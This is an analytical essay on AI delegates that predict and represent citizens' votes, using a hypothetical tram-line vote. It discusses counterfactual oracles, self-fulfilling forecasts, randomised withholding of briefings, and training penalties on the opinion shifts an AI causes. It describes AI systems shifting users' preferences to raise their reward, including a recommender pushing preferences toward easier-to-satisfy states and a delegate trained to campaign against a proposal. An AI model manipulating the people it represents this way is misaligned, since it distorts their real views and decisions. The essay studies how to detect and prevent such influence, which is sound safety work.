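A frozen model is useful only if it can predict how people would vote on issues they haven't discussed with it. In the Brazilian experiment, which Gudiño-Rosero first published with Grandi and Hidalgo in 2024, the best of six language models predicted 76.7% of choices between two policies, compared with 50% for guessing. The models, which are now old, learned from half of the 267 participants and predicted the choices of the other half from their demographic details and self-reported political leaning. The result shows how well a profile predicts someone's policy preferences, but not whether their early statements predict their later ones, because the researchers didn't split the data by time.

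Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, trained language models on people's own statements. The data came from small groups in the UK whose members wrote opinions on a political question, read an AI mediator's draft of a consensus statement, and criticised the draft. The researchers taught the models to write each person's critique from that person's opinion and the draft, then tested them on 462 people who weren't in the training data. When they replaced one or even all of the critiques in a group with the models' versions, the final statement lost little or none of its estimated value to the participants.

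This is encouraging, with several limits. Another model estimated the value, so no participant judged whether the critique represented them. The mediator tended to disregard unusual critiques, which hides a poor representative as long as the others do well. People also wrote their critiques in the same one-hour session as their opinions, so their views had little time to change. In one example, a participant feared that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad. The smaller trained model's critique agreed with the draft and described it as capturing the nuances well, while the larger model's critique included the participant's fear. Jarrett and colleagues say they intend such representatives for simulations and don't advocate using them in place of accountable humans.

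With a much longer record, a model's accuracy can come fairly close to how consistently people repeat their own answers. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 US adults for interviews of about two hours with an AI interviewer, followed by surveys. In the updated version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, simulations that combined the interview with survey answers predicted 72.8% of people's answers to other questions in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Simulations based only on demographic details predicted 60.4%. When participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, they matched their first answers 79.5% of the time, so a delegate shouldn't be expected to reach 100%.

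Other tests give much weaker results. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built "digital twins" from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people to 19 new studies. They scored each twin's answers by how close they were to the person's on the response scale, with a score of 1 for a perfect match. The twins averaged 0.748, and simulations given only 14 demographic facts averaged 0.746. The full record helped rank people relative to one another, but the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was still only about 0.20, and it was lower on political topics.

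Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, came closest to testing a frozen snapshot. They gave language models Dutch people's survey answers from before 2023 and had them predict the same people's answers from 2023 onwards. On the regularly repeated surveys, a model given no information about the person matched 48% of answers exactly, and the best model given the person's history matched 54%. The later questions were also new, so the result doesn't show whether the models erred because people's views had changed or because the models had failed to infer those views in the first place.

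Some of the gap between these studies comes from how they measured accuracy, but the kind of question probably matters too. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interview, but the interview and the remaining questions both covered broad subjects such as politics, family and religion. Peng and colleagues often asked about situations that the twins' records didn't cover. A vote on a particular tram line is more like the questions Peng and colleagues asked. A delegate with a long record can probably tell that a citizen distrusts large public projects, but may still know little about whether she wants the tram line.

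The models are more accurate for some people than for others. All six of Gudiño-Rosero's models were more accurate for liberals and for people with a college education. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Jia and colleagues found no large differences by gender, age or type of household, but didn't compare people by education or income. Their models were least accurate for people with unusual patterns of answers. A frozen model is therefore likely to serve an educated moderate better than someone with a rare mix of views. The second person arguably needs a personal delegate more, because no party offers that mix.

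### When a snapshot becomes worse than a contaminated record

Suppose support for the tram line rises by one point a month for outside reasons, and the slanted briefing adds six points whenever voters read it. One operator keeps the original snapshot, while another interviews voters again each month, just after the briefing.

| Months since snapshot | Support without briefings | Frozen snapshot | Interviews after the briefing |
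|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 48% | 54% |
| 3 | 51% | 48% | 57% |
| 6 | 54% | 48% | 60% |
| 9 | 57% | 48% | 63% |

The interviews are always six points too high. The snapshot starts with no error and gets one point worse each month, so it is more accurate than the interviews for the first six months and less accurate after that. In general, with an induced shift of *s* points and a steady drift of *d* points a month, the snapshot is more accurate for the first *s / d* months. An accurate but unevenly chosen summary might cause a 2.5-point shift, in which case the snapshot would be more accurate for two and a half months at the same rate of drift.

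After the second month, a majority would want the line even without any briefing, so relying on the snapshot leads the city to reject a line that its voters want. The contaminated interviews happen to lead to the right decision. If opinion drifted away from the line instead, the snapshot would stay right about the outcome for as long as the drift continued, while the interviews would show a false majority for almost four months. An operator can't know in advance which way opinion will drift.

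A drift of one point a month is fast, adding up to twelve points a year. That rate might be more realistic for opinions about a local project during a heated campaign than for settled opinions about taxation. Drift may also have no steady direction. If support moves up or down by one point at random each month, the typical error grows with the square root of time and takes 36 months to reach six points.

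Totals also hide changes that cancel out. If 4% of voters start supporting the line in a month and 3% turn against it, the city's support rises by only one point, but 7% of the delegates now hold the wrong view. Some of this movement is noise. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports data in which people who answered the same questions twice, ten days apart, gave answers on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint in 8.1% of cases. A snapshot is therefore wrong about some citizens within days, even if public opinion hasn't changed.

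An old record might also keep citizens from changing their views. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses the term "reward lock-in" for when an AI system unnaturally keeps a person attached to one set of goals. A citizen's views can still change after the preference model is frozen. But if the delegate keeps drafting opinions from a three-year-old interview and presenting them as the citizen's own, the writing experiments suggest that some people will come to agree with those opinions again.

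### New issues, thin records and other AI systems

On many issues, voters have no earlier view to protect. Most will have no opinion about a tram line, for example, until someone proposes one. A frozen model can then only predict their views from related statements, and the language model's leanings can affect the prediction. Peng and colleagues' twins were more willing than the people they represented to pay taxes for better healthcare, and more favourable towards algorithms in hiring. A fresh snapshot replaces the prediction with the voter's own answer, but an answer given without information may depend heavily on the wording of the question. The snapshot also leaves out anything useful the voter would learn from the briefing, which matters to those who think a delegate should represent informed views.

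Simulations are less accurate when they are based on little information. Park and colleagues also asked participants to write a short paragraph about themselves, and simulations based on it were right 59.7% of the time, no better than always choosing the most common answer (59.3%). Some people have left much longer records. Gudiño-Rosero mentions a digital twin of Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, trained partly on his own books. A system that learns from people's existing writing will tend to be most accurate for those who write for a living.

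The rule also creates a privacy risk. To apply it, the operator needs to know what each citizen had read before speaking, and a log of someone's political reading is sensitive even without their opinions. The operator can reduce the risk by storing only whether a statement came before or after a briefing on the same issue, and by keeping the log on the citizen's own device. The operator can also shorten the profile. Peng and colleagues replaced the full record of about 128,000 characters with a summary about a tenth as long, and the twins performed almost as well.

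Even a perfect log covers only the citizen's own delegate. Baseline views, as defined, include whatever a citizen picked up from a chatbot last week. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) reports that a language model, given the policy preferences of a sample of Germans, advised 29% of them to vote for the far-right AfD. A model built by experts advised 20% to vote for it, and 15% said they had done so, though some AfD voters may have been reluctant to admit it. If people follow such advice before they sign up for a delegate, their first snapshot will include its effects. The distinction between the delegate and other sources becomes doubtful when the same company's model runs both the chatbot and the delegate, because a slant they share would look like the citizen's own opinion.

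### Expiry dates, re-interviews and abstention

An operator can keep ageing records from misleading the delegate by giving each statement an expiry date. If the city tolerates an error of two points and views drift by one point a month, a statement should expire after two months. The date should depend on the kind of statement. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) built profiles from American survey answers about privacy. Profiles based on people's behaviour in 2014 were out of date nine years later, while those based on attitudes held up better. However, behaviour was the better guide to individuals, so the longest-lasting statements may be the least useful for predicting a particular vote. A delegate might keep a citizen's general attitude to public spending for years but discard her opinion of a particular tram route after a few months.

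Once a statement has expired, the delegate needs a new one, and the best time to ask is just before a briefing. In the earlier example of slanted monthly briefings, a reader's views end up about 4.2 points from the baseline. An interview straight after a briefing records all of that shift, while one just before the next briefing records about 1.7 points because the rest has faded. Asking before the briefing therefore removes about 60% of the contamination without making the record any older. The remaining 1.7 points come from using fresh answers from people who have had a delegate for some time. Frequent interviews also take up time that a delegate is supposed to save, and citizens who stop answering will have expired records.

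The delegate can abstain for these citizens, but this works only if its confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. According to *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), Small and colleagues found in 2023 that language models could predict people's votes on new policy statements from their earlier votes, and that the predictions were well calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, so an operator can set a confidence threshold below which the delegate doesn't vote.

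When delegates abstain, the groups they predict less accurately lose more votes. Suppose half of the tram city's 100,000 voters are graduates, and 40% of graduates and 56% of the others want the line. Overall support is 48%. If delegates abstain for 10% of graduates and 30% of non-graduates, graduates cast 45,000 of the remaining 80,000 votes, and support falls to 47%. That drop could decide a close vote. The delegate can limit the damage by asking the citizen directly whenever it would otherwise abstain, as long as it asks before the briefing.

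## Withholding the delegate's messages from randomly chosen citizens

For each issue, the operator picks some citizens by lottery, sends them none of the delegate's messages about it, and asks for their views on the same day as everyone else's. This group can show what citizens currently think when they haven't received the messages, whereas an earlier snapshot of views goes out of date.

Comparing the answers of citizens who received the delegate's messages with the answers of those who didn't measures how much the messages shifted people's answers, whether the shift came from an incentive to influence or was a side effect. The operator can also withhold some output during training and score the delegate only on that output, so that changing a reader's mind can't raise the score. This removes the incentive to influence, but people still read most of the output, and it can change their views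 as a side effect.

### What field experiments with voters show

Researchers have withheld campaign messages from real voters on a far larger scale than a delegate would need. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) studied an $8.9 million advertising programme in five battleground states during the 2020 US presidential election. For eight months, the treatment group saw social media adverts against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden. On average, the programme did not change turnout. Turnout rose sharply across the country that year, so someone who simply compared it with the previous election could have wrongly credited the adverts with raising it.

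A control group can also show that a well-meant message backfired. Keane and Nickerson (2017) report an experiment in which a campaign tried to raise turnout by sending mail to young Latino voters in Colorado who seldom voted. One version said that 90% of young Latinos intended to vote in the 2008 election. Another added that only 20% had voted in 2006, and its recipients voted less often than people who received no mail. The campaign had no reason to suspect that the added fact would lower turnout. A delegate's side effects could be just as hard to foresee from the text of a briefing.

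These experiments could measure turnout from public records of who voted. A delegate's operator has to ask people what they think, and the question may be slanted. If both groups answer the same question, a slant that affects them equally cancels out when the operator subtracts one group's support from the other's. The slant still distorts the baseline, so the operator may have a good estimate of how much the messages shifted opinion but a poor one of what people would have thought without them.

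Unopened messages also make the briefing's effect harder to measure. If the briefing moves its readers by six points but only half of the recipients open it, the two groups will differ by three points. That figure is right for the effect on the city but understates the effect on readers. Comparing only the readers with the unexposed group would be misleading, because people who open political messages differ from those who don't. One remedy is a placebo, which *Can Raising the Stakes of Election Outcomes Increase Participation* used in an experiment with about 24,500 treatment letters in Connecticut's 2013 municipal elections. A delegate could send the unexposed group a similar-looking message about an unrelated subject, and the operator could then compare the people who opened the briefing with those who opened the placebo.

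### How many citizens have to go without

Suppose the tram city withholds the briefing from 1,000 of its 100,000 voters, and 48% of them favour the line. The margin of error for baseline support, at the usual 95% level, is

*1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031*

or 3.1 percentage points. Baseline support is therefore probably between 44.9% and 51.1%. The briefed group is so large that its 54% adds almost no uncertainty, so the operator can be confident that the briefing shifted opinion, by somewhere between three and nine points. But the operator still can't tell which side would have had the majority without it.

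Reducing the margin to two points takes about 2,400 unexposed citizens. Even with that many, if true baseline support is 48%, about half of all samples will show support above 48%, and their margins will include 50%. The city would need about 4,900 unexposed citizens for an 80% chance of a margin that excludes 50%.

Small communities have to withhold the briefing from a much larger share of their citizens. A sample from a small population is somewhat more informative, because it covers more of the people the operator wants to know about. The number needed is

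*n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1) / N)*

where *n₀* is the number needed in a very large population and *N* is the actual population. In a ward of 2,000 voters, the 2,400 falls to about 1,090, which is still more than half the ward. A platform as small as Habermolt would learn very little. If it split the 91 users in its published data in half, the difference between the two halves would have a margin of about 20 points.

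Early snapshots can reduce these numbers, even when they are too old for the delegate to vote on. If every voter answered a question about the line before the campaign, the operator needs the unexposed group only to find out how views have changed since. If the correlation between people's early and later answers is 0.7, the early answers account for 0.7², or 49%, of the variation in the later ones, and the number of people needed falls by about the same proportion, from 2,400 to about 1,200.

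### Correcting the total but not the delegates

With a good estimate of the shift, the operator can subtract six points from the briefed group's 54% and report baseline support of about 48%. The operator can't use the same estimate to correct any one citizen's delegate. If the briefing turned nobody against the line, six of every 54 briefed supporters owe their position to it, but the operator can't tell from the comparison which six. If the operator picked six of the 54 delegates at random and switched their votes, each switch would have an eight-in-nine chance of overriding someone who had supported the line all along.

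More than six people in every hundred may also have changed their minds, because a briefing that wins over eight and puts off two produces the same net change. Breaking the results down by district or age group helps a little, but the groups soon become too small. A district with a tenth of the city's voters would contain about 100 of the 1,000 unexposed citizens, so its baseline estimate would have a margin of error of nearly ten points.

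The corrected total is more useful as a check on the whole vote. A city could agree in advance to postpone a decision if the delegates vote one way and the estimate of baseline support clearly points the other. An operator could also use the measured shift as a penalty in training, although some training methods use random recommendations as the baseline instead of silence.

### Rotating the withheld issues

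If the same people always went without briefings, they would be worse informed than their neighbours for as long as the scheme lasted. The operator can avoid this by drawing a new group for each issue. With 2,400 unexposed citizens per issue and 50 votes a year, an average citizen in the tram city would miss 1.2 briefings a year. Rotation helps much less in the ward of 2,000, where everyone would miss more than half of the briefings.

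Rotation also hides shifts that build up over time. In the earlier example of slanted monthly briefings, regular readers end up 4.2 points from their baseline views just after each briefing. Someone who misses this month's briefing is still 1.7 points from baseline because of the previous ones. The comparison therefore finds a shift of only 2.5 points instead of the full 4.2.

To measure the whole 4.2 points, the operator would have to keep some people unexposed throughout, as in the eight-month advertising experiment. A small permanent group of volunteers might be acceptable, but people who volunteer to go without political briefings are unlikely to be typical voters. The operator could recruit more volunteers than the group needs, choose its members by lottery, and send the rest the usual briefings. Comparing the two sets of volunteers would then be fair, though the result might not apply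 to everyone else.

### When the briefing reaches people who never received it

Spillover is more dangerous than a small sample because it biases the estimate without widening the margin of error. In the earlier example, half of the briefing's six-point effect spread to the unbriefed group, raising its support from 48% to 51%. The operator would wrongly conclude that a majority would have wanted the line even without the briefing.

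A larger sample makes this worse. With 10,000 unexposed citizens, the margin of error falls to about one point, so the city gets a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. As long as unexposed people shift in the same direction as readers, the comparison makes the delegate look less influential than it is.

The operator can withhold briefings from whole neighbourhoods instead of scattered individuals, so that most of an unexposed citizen's neighbours are unexposed too. This requires withholding briefings from more people, because neighbours tend to think alike and each additional one provides less new information. If each neighbourhood has 200 voters and differences between neighbourhoods account for only 2% of the variation in opinion, the required number rises about fivefold, from 2,400 people to 12,000, or 60 neighbourhoods.

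Another option is to vary the share of people in each neighbourhood who receive the briefing. Suppose support among unbriefed people is 51% where almost everyone else was briefed and 49.5% where half were. If the briefing's indirect effect on them is proportional to the share of people briefed, support would be 48% where nobody was, which is the correct baseline. This estimate assumes that people influence each other mainly within their neighbourhood. It fails if a local newspaper reprints the briefing, or if everyone in the city reads a consensus statement that delegates have written together.

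### Rewarding only the answers that nobody read

The idea of using non-exposure in training comes from work on oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle can affect the world because people act on its answers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a trusted system that forecasts that a company's shares will be worthless within a week. Investors lose confidence, the company goes bankrupt, and the system receives a perfect score for accuracy.

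*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed a "counterfactual oracle", which gets no reward for forecasts that come true because people read them. It works in four steps.

1. Someone asks about a quantity *F* that can be measured later, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle gives an answer *o*, with no information about whether anyone will read it.
3. A lottery decides what happens to the answer. With some small probability there is an erasure event, *E*. Nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of *F* and scores the answer.
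4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and its task ends. Only then do people read the answer.

The reward is

*R = I_E × S(F, o)*

where *I_E* is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. *S* is a proper scoring rule, which means that the expected score is highest when the answer equals the expected value of *F*. A common example is the negative squared error, *−(F − o)²*. If *m* is the expected value of *F*, the expected score is

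*−(variance of F) − (m − o)²*

The oracle can't do anything about the first term, and the second is highest when *o = m*.

Because the reward is zero whenever people read the answer, the expected reward is

*𝔼(R) = P(E) × 𝔼(S(F, o) | E)*

where *𝔼* stands for an expected value and *P(E)* is the probability of an erasure. The best answer is therefore *𝔼(F | E)*, the value of *F* to expect if nobody reads the answer. In that case *o* can't affect *F*, so the oracle has nothing to gain from a self-fulfilling forecast. Making erasures rarer doesn't change the best answer, though it does slow down learning.

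*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) explains the design with the kind of arrow diagram that Farquhar and colleagues use. When people read the answer, no arrow leads to the reward, because it is always zero. When the system can earn a reward, no arrow leads from the answer to the world. The system therefore never has both the incentive and the ability to influence the world.

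Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people read it, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from forecasts that were erased before anyone read them. Its error fell to zero on unread forecasts, but not on those that people read.

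For a company that would make a profit of 6 if nobody read the forecast, the trained network forecasts 6. Once people read that, the profit becomes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so publishing the forecast raises the profit by 30% even though the network had no incentive to raise it. The only forecast that would come true after publication is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

### What a delegate could learn this way

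A draft opinion is a kind of forecast of what the citizen would say. To apply the oracle's reward, the operator hides the drafts from a few randomly chosen citizens, asks them for their own opinions, and scores how well each draft matches. If the operator hides 2% of drafts in the tram city, each vote provides 2,000 scored examples. With 50 votes a year, one citizen's delegate would get only about one example, but all the delegates run on the same model, so they can learn from each other's examples.

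The operator has to withhold everything the delegate would say about the issue, since a citizen who has read the briefing is already exposed even if she never sees the draft. The design also can't be used to score the briefing itself, because a briefing is useful only if someone reads it. The operator would have to train the delegate to write briefings in some other way, for example by having independent reviewers check their accuracy and balance.

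The operator can score the delegate only on questions whose answers can be measured when the message is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is useful only if someone tries the treatment after the answer is erased. A delegate can find out whether a voter supports the tram line by asking her, but it can't get feedback on whether she would enjoy using the line unless the city builds it.

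Delegates also raise a problem that a single forecast doesn't, because they deal with the same people repeatedly. A briefing in March could make a citizen's views simpler and easier to predict, which would help the delegate score well on a hidden draft in April. To remove the incentive to do this, training must credit each draft only with its own score and never credit earlier messages with later success. Developers could still bring the incentive back by releasing whichever version of the model scores best after months of use. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) rules out both this kind of selection and direct rewards for consequences.

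There is also a problem if people turn to another AI system when the first one is silent. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that an oracle may then forecast what happens after people read the second oracle's answer. With two oracles, the desired forecast is *𝔼(F | E₁, E₂)*, in which both answers are hidden, but the first oracle is rewarded for *𝔼(F | E₁)*. Many voters who get no briefing about the tram would probably ask a chatbot. The delegate would then learn their views after they had talked to the chatbot, and if the same model runs both systems, hiding the delegate's messages achieves little.

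### Whether the unread answer describes the wrong world

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking what would happen if nobody read the answer, because anyone who has read it knows that this assumption is false. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer "describes the wrong world". For example, an investor who reads a profit forecast of 6 and then sees a profit of 7.8 has good reason to complain.

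How much this matters for a delegate depends on what the answer is for. A record of baseline views should describe a world without the delegate's influence, so the unread case is the right one. But if every briefing includes a public forecast such as "48% of voters support the tram", people may respond to the number itself, and readers will want to know the result of the vote after that response.

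Heitzig accepts that an oracle's answers will influence people, since people consult it in order to act on what they learn. He is more concerned about cases where several forecasts would each come true if published. In his example, investors will read an oracle's estimate of a startup's chance of success. Estimates of 10%, 80% and 90% would each prove correct if announced, though 80% only precariously. An oracle that picks one of these is choosing the startup's odds, and a capable system could learn to make that choice for its own ends.

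His solution is for the oracle to report a set of values according to a fixed rule. Let *f(C)* be the probability that would result if the oracle announced the set *C*. The rule requires that

*C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }*

Here *C′* is any part of the set that a reader might settle on. Each value in the set must be one that would result if readers acted on some part of the set, and acting on any part must lead to a value in the set. The oracle reports the smallest set that meets these conditions, which exists by the Knaster–Tarski theorem. This rule fully determines the answer, so the oracle has no choice about what to report.

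The result is easy to calculate in simple cases. Suppose some voters like to be on the winning side, so that announcing *p*% support for the tram line leads to actual support of *(26 + p/2)*%. Baseline support is 48%. Announcing 48% produces 50%, announcing 50% produces 51%, and further repetitions approach 52%, the only forecast that comes true once published. If people's response to a range always falls within their responses to the individual numbers in it, the smallest interval that works runs from the baseline to this final value. The oracle would therefore announce "48% to 52%", which is accurate but doesn't tell voters which side will win.

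Whoever runs the oracle also has to choose in advance between the smallest set and a variant that must include every self-fulfilling forecast. In the startup example, Heitzig sets the baseline at 40%. The smallest set then contains 10% but neither 80% nor 90%, because repeated announcements starting from 40% lead downwards. The variant gives 10% to 90%, which treats those forecasts equally but is almost useless to the founder. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate *f* for announcements that nobody has made, and he has not tested his mathematical results on real readers.

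LawZero's Scientist AI programme aims to build AI that predicts without pursuing goals. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead suggests training the system only with questions of the form "what would be the probability of *Y* if you were to output *q*?", for many values of *q*. The question allows for people reading *q*, so Heitzig's objection to unread answers doesn't apply. In the company example, the system would learn that announcing 6 leads to 7.8 and announcing 10.5 leads to 10.5. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make sure such predictions are accurate.

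Bengio and colleagues develop this into a two-part design. A predictor estimates what would follow from each possible announcement, and its training never uses the consequences of its own announcements as a reward. A separate program, the scaffold, then looks for a forecast that would still be correct after publication:

*q = Q(y | x, do(announce q))*

Here *Q* is the predictor's estimate of *y* in context *x*, and *do* means that the estimate treats the announcement as an action with effects. If several forecasts pass this test, the scaffold chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as choosing the one least likely to cause harm. If none passes, it can release the one that comes closest.

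Auditable criteria are better than a hidden preference but may not be good enough for a vote. Suppose announcing 47% support would make the tram line lose and announcing 53% would make it win, and both forecasts would come true. By picking the less harmful forecast, the scaffold would also decide the vote. Heitzig offers his set as a neutral rule for this step, though he notes that his method produces a set while the scaffold releases a single answer. For a public vote, reporting the whole range or publishing no forecast seems safer.

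### Erasing the message only in the model

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an oracle that withholds its answers only in a simulation, so no real person has to go without them. The oracle first learns a model of the world from records of past events. It then builds an imaginary version of the world in which people always see a blank screen instead of an answer. It chooses the answer that would best predict what happens in that imaginary world, and shows it to people in the real world.

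With this design, a delegate could brief everyone in the tram city and still make predictions about their baseline views. But if everyone always gets a briefing, the system has no record of what people think without one. Holtman acknowledges this difficulty and describes the random erasures in Armstrong and O'Rourke's design as exploration that supplies the missing data. Without those erasures, the model's estimate of baseline support for the tram line would be a guess. If the estimate were 51%, the operator would have no unbriefed voters to check it against.

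Holtman suggests a partial solution that uses records of people who received answers to other questions. Voters who read a briefing about schools, for example, can show what people think about trams when they haven't read a tram briefing. This works well if chance decides who gets which briefing, as it does under rotation, but badly if citizens choose their own topics, because people who ask about schools probably differ from those who ask about trams. Occasionally withholding briefings at random could keep the model accurate while leaving far fewer people without briefings than a new measurement for every vote would. The chatbot problem remains, because people who see a blank screen in the imaginary world can also ask another system.

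### Who goes without a briefing

Withholding briefings treats citizens unequally in a process where their votes are supposed to count equally. A lottery gives everyone the same chance of missing a briefing, and rotation evens out the number each person misses, but neither adjusts for how much an issue matters to each person. If a shopkeeper on the tram route misses the tram briefing, being well informed about nine other votes does little to make up for it.

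Citizens who don't receive the briefing may not be the ones who lose out. In the Colorado experiment, the message that backfired affected the people who received it. If the tram briefing is slanted, voters who miss it avoid the slant, and the operator can't know whether it is slanted before measuring the shift. Medical trials are justified in a similar way when doctors don't know whether a new treatment is better than the old one. As an operator gathers good evidence that the briefings are accurate and balanced, withholding them from thousands of people for every vote becomes harder to defend.

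In a small community, the experiment can also change the result of a vote. In the ward of 2,000 voters, 1,090 go without the briefing. Suppose the briefing raises support for the line from 48% to 52%. If everyone read it, the line would win. With the experiment running, 52% of the 910 briefed voters and 48% of the others support the line, which comes to 49.8% overall, and it loses. That is how the ward would have voted without the briefing, but if the briefing had corrected a misunderstanding about the cost, the experiment would have stopped the ward from making a better-informed decision.

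Citizens should at least know about the lottery when they sign up. It is harder to decide whether to tell them each time they miss a briefing. Citizens who are told may look for the information elsewhere, perhaps from a chatbot, which would muddy the comparison, while those who aren't told may assume that nothing important is coming up for a vote. Giving the unexposed group a short official description of the proposal would prevent that misunderstanding. The comparison would then measure how much the delegate's briefing adds to the official text, including any slant, instead of its effect compared with receiving no information.

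The operator can avoid most of the unfairness by delaying the briefing instead of withholding it. For example, the exposed group gets the briefing on Monday, the operator asks both groups for their views on Tuesday, the unexposed group gets the briefing on Wednesday, and everyone votes on Friday. All voters then have the same information when they vote, and the comparison still accounts for the week's news. The delay has to be long enough for the first group to read the briefing but short enough to limit how far it spreads to the second. The operator can't measure how long the shift in views lasts, because there is no unexposed group from Wednesday onwards.

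## Penalising the delegate in training for the shifts it causes

Comparing readers with unexposed citizens measures a shift only after real people have read the message, and training a model takes far more trial messages than any city could test on its voters. To make the training score fall as the induced shift grows, the developer therefore has to predict each message's shift before anyone reads it. The idea comes from 2022 work by Carroll and colleagues on recommender systems.

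### Predicting a shift before anyone is exposed

The method starts from records of the items a recommender offered at each step and the one the user chose. Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on these records to predict a user's next choice from the earlier ones. The network first estimates the user's current preferences, and a fixed formula then turns that estimate into a probability for each item on offer. To predict well, the network has to learn how the items offered earlier changed users' preferences.

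The formula is based on the assumption that people are more likely to choose an item the better it matches their preferences. Carroll and colleagues consider an assumption of this kind almost unavoidable, because the data contain only choices and nobody can observe preferences directly.

The developer can then test a new recommender on simulated users. The recommender offers a selection, the network predicts a choice, and the developer adds both to the user's history and repeats the process. Averaging many runs gives a forecast of how the recommender would change people's preferences.

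A penalty also requires estimating what the same user's preferences would have been otherwise. Earlier recommenders have already influenced existing users, so another network estimates their initial preferences from their later choices. A third network predicts how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. For a delegate, the equivalent would be estimates of a citizen's views after exposure and of her baseline views.

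### Safe shifts and the penalised objective

Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a bad shift. They pick a few courses that preferences could take and that they are willing to trust, call these "safe shifts", and penalise distance from them. Let *u* be the user's preferences at a given step, *u_safe* the preferences the user would have had on the safe course, and *x* the item the user picks. Engagement is the match between item and preferences, written *x · u*. The distance is

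*D = Σ 𝔼(x · u − x · u_safe)*

summed over all steps. It measures how much less the user's picks would have appealed to them if their preferences had followed the safe course.

Carroll and colleagues consider two standards for a safe preference shift. The first is that preferences stay as they were at the start, which they call very crude, since people change their minds anyway. The second is "natural preference shifts", ideally the changes that would occur in someone who could see all the content there is and had the ability to take it in. No such person exists to supply data, so they substitute someone whose recommender picks content at random.

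The full objective is engagement minus a weighted penalty for each distance:

*engagement − ν₁ × D_initial − ν₂ × D_natural*

Because each distance is itself a difference in engagement, this multiplies out to

*(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) × E_current + ν₁ × E_initial + ν₂ × E_natural*

where each *E* is the engagement that the user's picks would produce under those preferences. With both weights at one third, all three terms count equally, as they did in the experiments. If the weights add up to one, the current preferences drop out and the system is rewarded as if it had changed nobody's mind, which is a separate design.

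### The simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, because estimated preferences can be checked against true ones only in a simulation. They used 10,000 histories of ten steps each. Preferences were directions on a circle, and users started at around 130°. Users chose more consistently when their preferences were near 80° and especially near 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting preferences there. Preferences mostly drifted towards 80° under random recommendations, but a recommender that used reinforcement learning to maximise long-run engagement drove them towards 270°.

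| Recommender | Engagement | Under initial preferences | Under natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Short-horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, users of the long-horizon recommender ended up liking what they got, but would have had little interest in it under their original preferences. The penalty reversed this, but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight, which seems to understate it. Engagement also fell below the 5.71 achieved by a recommender that had no penalty and considered only the next step. A company that cares mainly about engagement would therefore rather give up long-term planning than accept the penalty, although its users' preferences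 would then move much further from both safe courses.

The penalised training maximised the summed score, so the score's rise from 6.33 to 16.05 shows that the training worked but is little evidence of whether users were better off. Carroll and colleagues also chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to influence people. They adapted their simulated users from an economic model in which people drift towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty can counteract such an incentive, but not how strong the incentive would be with real people.

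The table also shows that the "distance" *D* measures can be negative. For the penalised long-horizon recommender, engagement is 5.28 under current preferences and 6.21 under the initial ones, so the distance from the initial preferences is −0.93. Users received items that suited their old preferences better than their current ones, and the objective rewarded this instead of penalising it. A delegate trained in this way could score well by voting according to what a citizen used to think.

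### How heavy the penalty has to be

In the tram city, the developer rewards the model for the percentage of voters who are content with the result. Suppose the developer now subtracts *λ* for every point by which a briefing shifts support, in either direction. The neutral briefing shifts nothing and scores 52. The slanted one scores 54 − 6*λ*, so it loses once

*54 − 6λ < 52, or λ > 1/3*

However, the equally strong briefing against the line starts from 58, so it loses only when *λ* is greater than 1.

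| Penalty weight *λ* | Neutral briefing | Slanted for the line | Slanted against the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 54 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 52 | 51 | 55 |
| 1.2 | 52 | 46.8 | 50.8 |

A developer who compared only the neutral briefing with the one favouring the tram line might set the penalty weight at 0.5. Training would then push the model to campaign against the line. When a majority decides, one point of shift can add at most one point of contentment, so a weight above 1 removes the incentive to campaign for either side.

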